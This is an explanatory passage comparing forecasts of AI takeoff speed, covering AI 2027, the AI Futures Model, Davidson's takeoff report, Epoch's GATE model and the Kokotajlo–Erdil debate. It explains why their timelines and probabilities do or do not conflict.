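The second method, which adjusts a survey of five current and former AI company employees, gave 24. The two methods agree, but they aren't independent, because both include the same factor of 2.5 from a survey of eight people. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower takeoff, with medians of about half a year for the first step and a year for the second.

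The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this method. It focuses on research taste because the limited compute for experiments eventually restricts the gains from faster coding. Taste can sustain its own acceleration under a condition similar to the earlier requirement that r exceed 1, except that better software makes each experiment more valuable instead of increasing the number of AI researchers.

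In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which it now bases on how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The model also gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median, partly because the simulated company can add compute.

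In the model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, because some parameters speed up both. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if AI that can do the research arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Abilities can take off before output does

Davidson's full 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of AI's abilities from that of its effects. Regulation or safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of most of the economy for decades. The effects could also take off faster than the abilities did if organisations adopt better AI with shorter delays.

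Davidson measures effects instead of abilities by using the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. He also considers a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By both measures, takeoff begins only when the economy responds, even if a laboratory is already full of superhuman researchers.

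GDP can respond weakly to AI progress even without delays in adoption. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive work from AI raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. AI therefore has to improve technology or build more machines before output can grow much further. AI 2027 has a similar lag. In Lifland's account of the scenario, AI's abilities explode in 2027, and an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots, follows in 2028.

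GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, produces very fast economic growth from a fairly gradual rise in AI ability. In its default settings, AI needs about 200,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20% of them, compared with 10,000 times in Davidson's central case. If effective compute grew elevenfold a year without extra help from AI, going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take about five years in GATE and four in Davidson's model. Economic growth in GATE can pass 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, because every newly automated task adds to output immediately.

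The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim their models describe the period after full automation well. These models are therefore weak evidence against the last and fastest part of AI 2027's takeoff.

### Why Erdil expects a slower path

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave their probabilities that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously worked at Epoch AI, also discussed GATE on the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?* podcast.

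Erdil says the main disagreement is over the software-only singularity. In Erdil's version, chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed, and the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before running out, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

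This is a much stronger condition than r > 1. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. The table shows how much software would have to improve, after AI takes over all the research, for progress to become 20 times as fast as it was at that moment. It uses three published estimates of r and assumes that doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress.

| Returns to research (r) | Doublings needed | Total gain in software efficiency |
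|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (running language models) | 66 | About 10^20-fold |
| 1.2 (computer vision) | 26 | About 60-million-fold |
| 1.89 (training language models) | 9 | About 600-fold |

Software would almost certainly reach its limits first if r is 1.07, but an improvement of a few hundredfold would be enough if r is 1.89. Someone who thinks r is probably above 1 could therefore still reasonably share Erdil's doubts.

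But progress could also jump when AI takes over the research, before this feedback has had any effect. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the first superhuman AI researcher makes software progress 25 times as fast as people would alone. At that speed, ten years of human-only progress takes under five months. If this estimate is right, takeoff would be extremely fast even without further acceleration, at least until the easy ideas run out. The size of this jump may matter as much as the value of r, and the evidence for it is a handful of surveys.

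Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027 if companies don't slow down substantially. He expects that progress will then accelerate, probably by a lot, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly. Davidson also argues, in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), that a shortage of data would not stop a software explosion.

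For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can win any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predicted dates seem to have moved earlier. A previous Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had also worked at Epoch AI, opened with the view that artificial general intelligence was three decades away.

### Which speeds conflict

The forecasts start and stop their clocks at different points.

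| Forecast | Start | End | Time or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | Median of 3 years |
| Davidson, next stage | AI matches professionals | AI far surpasses them | Probably under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | ASI | Median of about 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
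| Erdil, November 2026 | Date of the debate | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Date of the debate | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

Davidson's three years and AI 2027's one year don't conflict, because they mostly describe different stages. Davidson's three years end when AI can do all cognitive tasks, while much of AI 2027's year comes after AI has matched the best researchers. For that later stage, Davidson estimates under a year, which is close to the nine months between Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for SAR and ASI. The earlier stage takes about a year and a half in AI 2027, counting from early 2026, when AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast, to SAR in August 2027. That is faster than Davidson's median but well within his range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The comparison is rough because Davidson counts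 all cognitive work and SAR covers only AI research.

Lifland's two forecasts conflict less than they appear to in the table. An Automated Coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder, so the later forecast covers a longer path. The AI Futures Project compared its two models from the superhuman coder onwards, and the newer one still had a slower median. Since the milestones are the same in that comparison, the difference comes from the assumptions about research taste and compute.

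Growth forecasts need not conflict with any of these, because research can speed up long before economic output does. A forecast of ordinary GDP growth until 2029 and a forecast of superhuman AI researchers by 2028 could both be right. The two forecasters would disagree if the first expected ordinary growth because they thought AI would remain unable to do research.

Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 also refer to different events, so the 13-year gap doesn't show how much they disagree. The 2040 date is for full automation. If that includes physical work, almost every forecast puts it later than superhuman research, including AI 2027, where robots come after superintelligence.

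Their probabilities for an explosion before 2029 do conflict, because both refer to the same event and deadline. Patel reports that the two didn't consider the difference huge. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4, so Erdil would reach even odds after seeing evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up research. That assessment is weaker evidence on the question that divides Erdil and Kokotajlo, which is how much further progress can accelerate on the same chips once AI does all the work. METR measured how much faster progress has become while people still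 direct the work.
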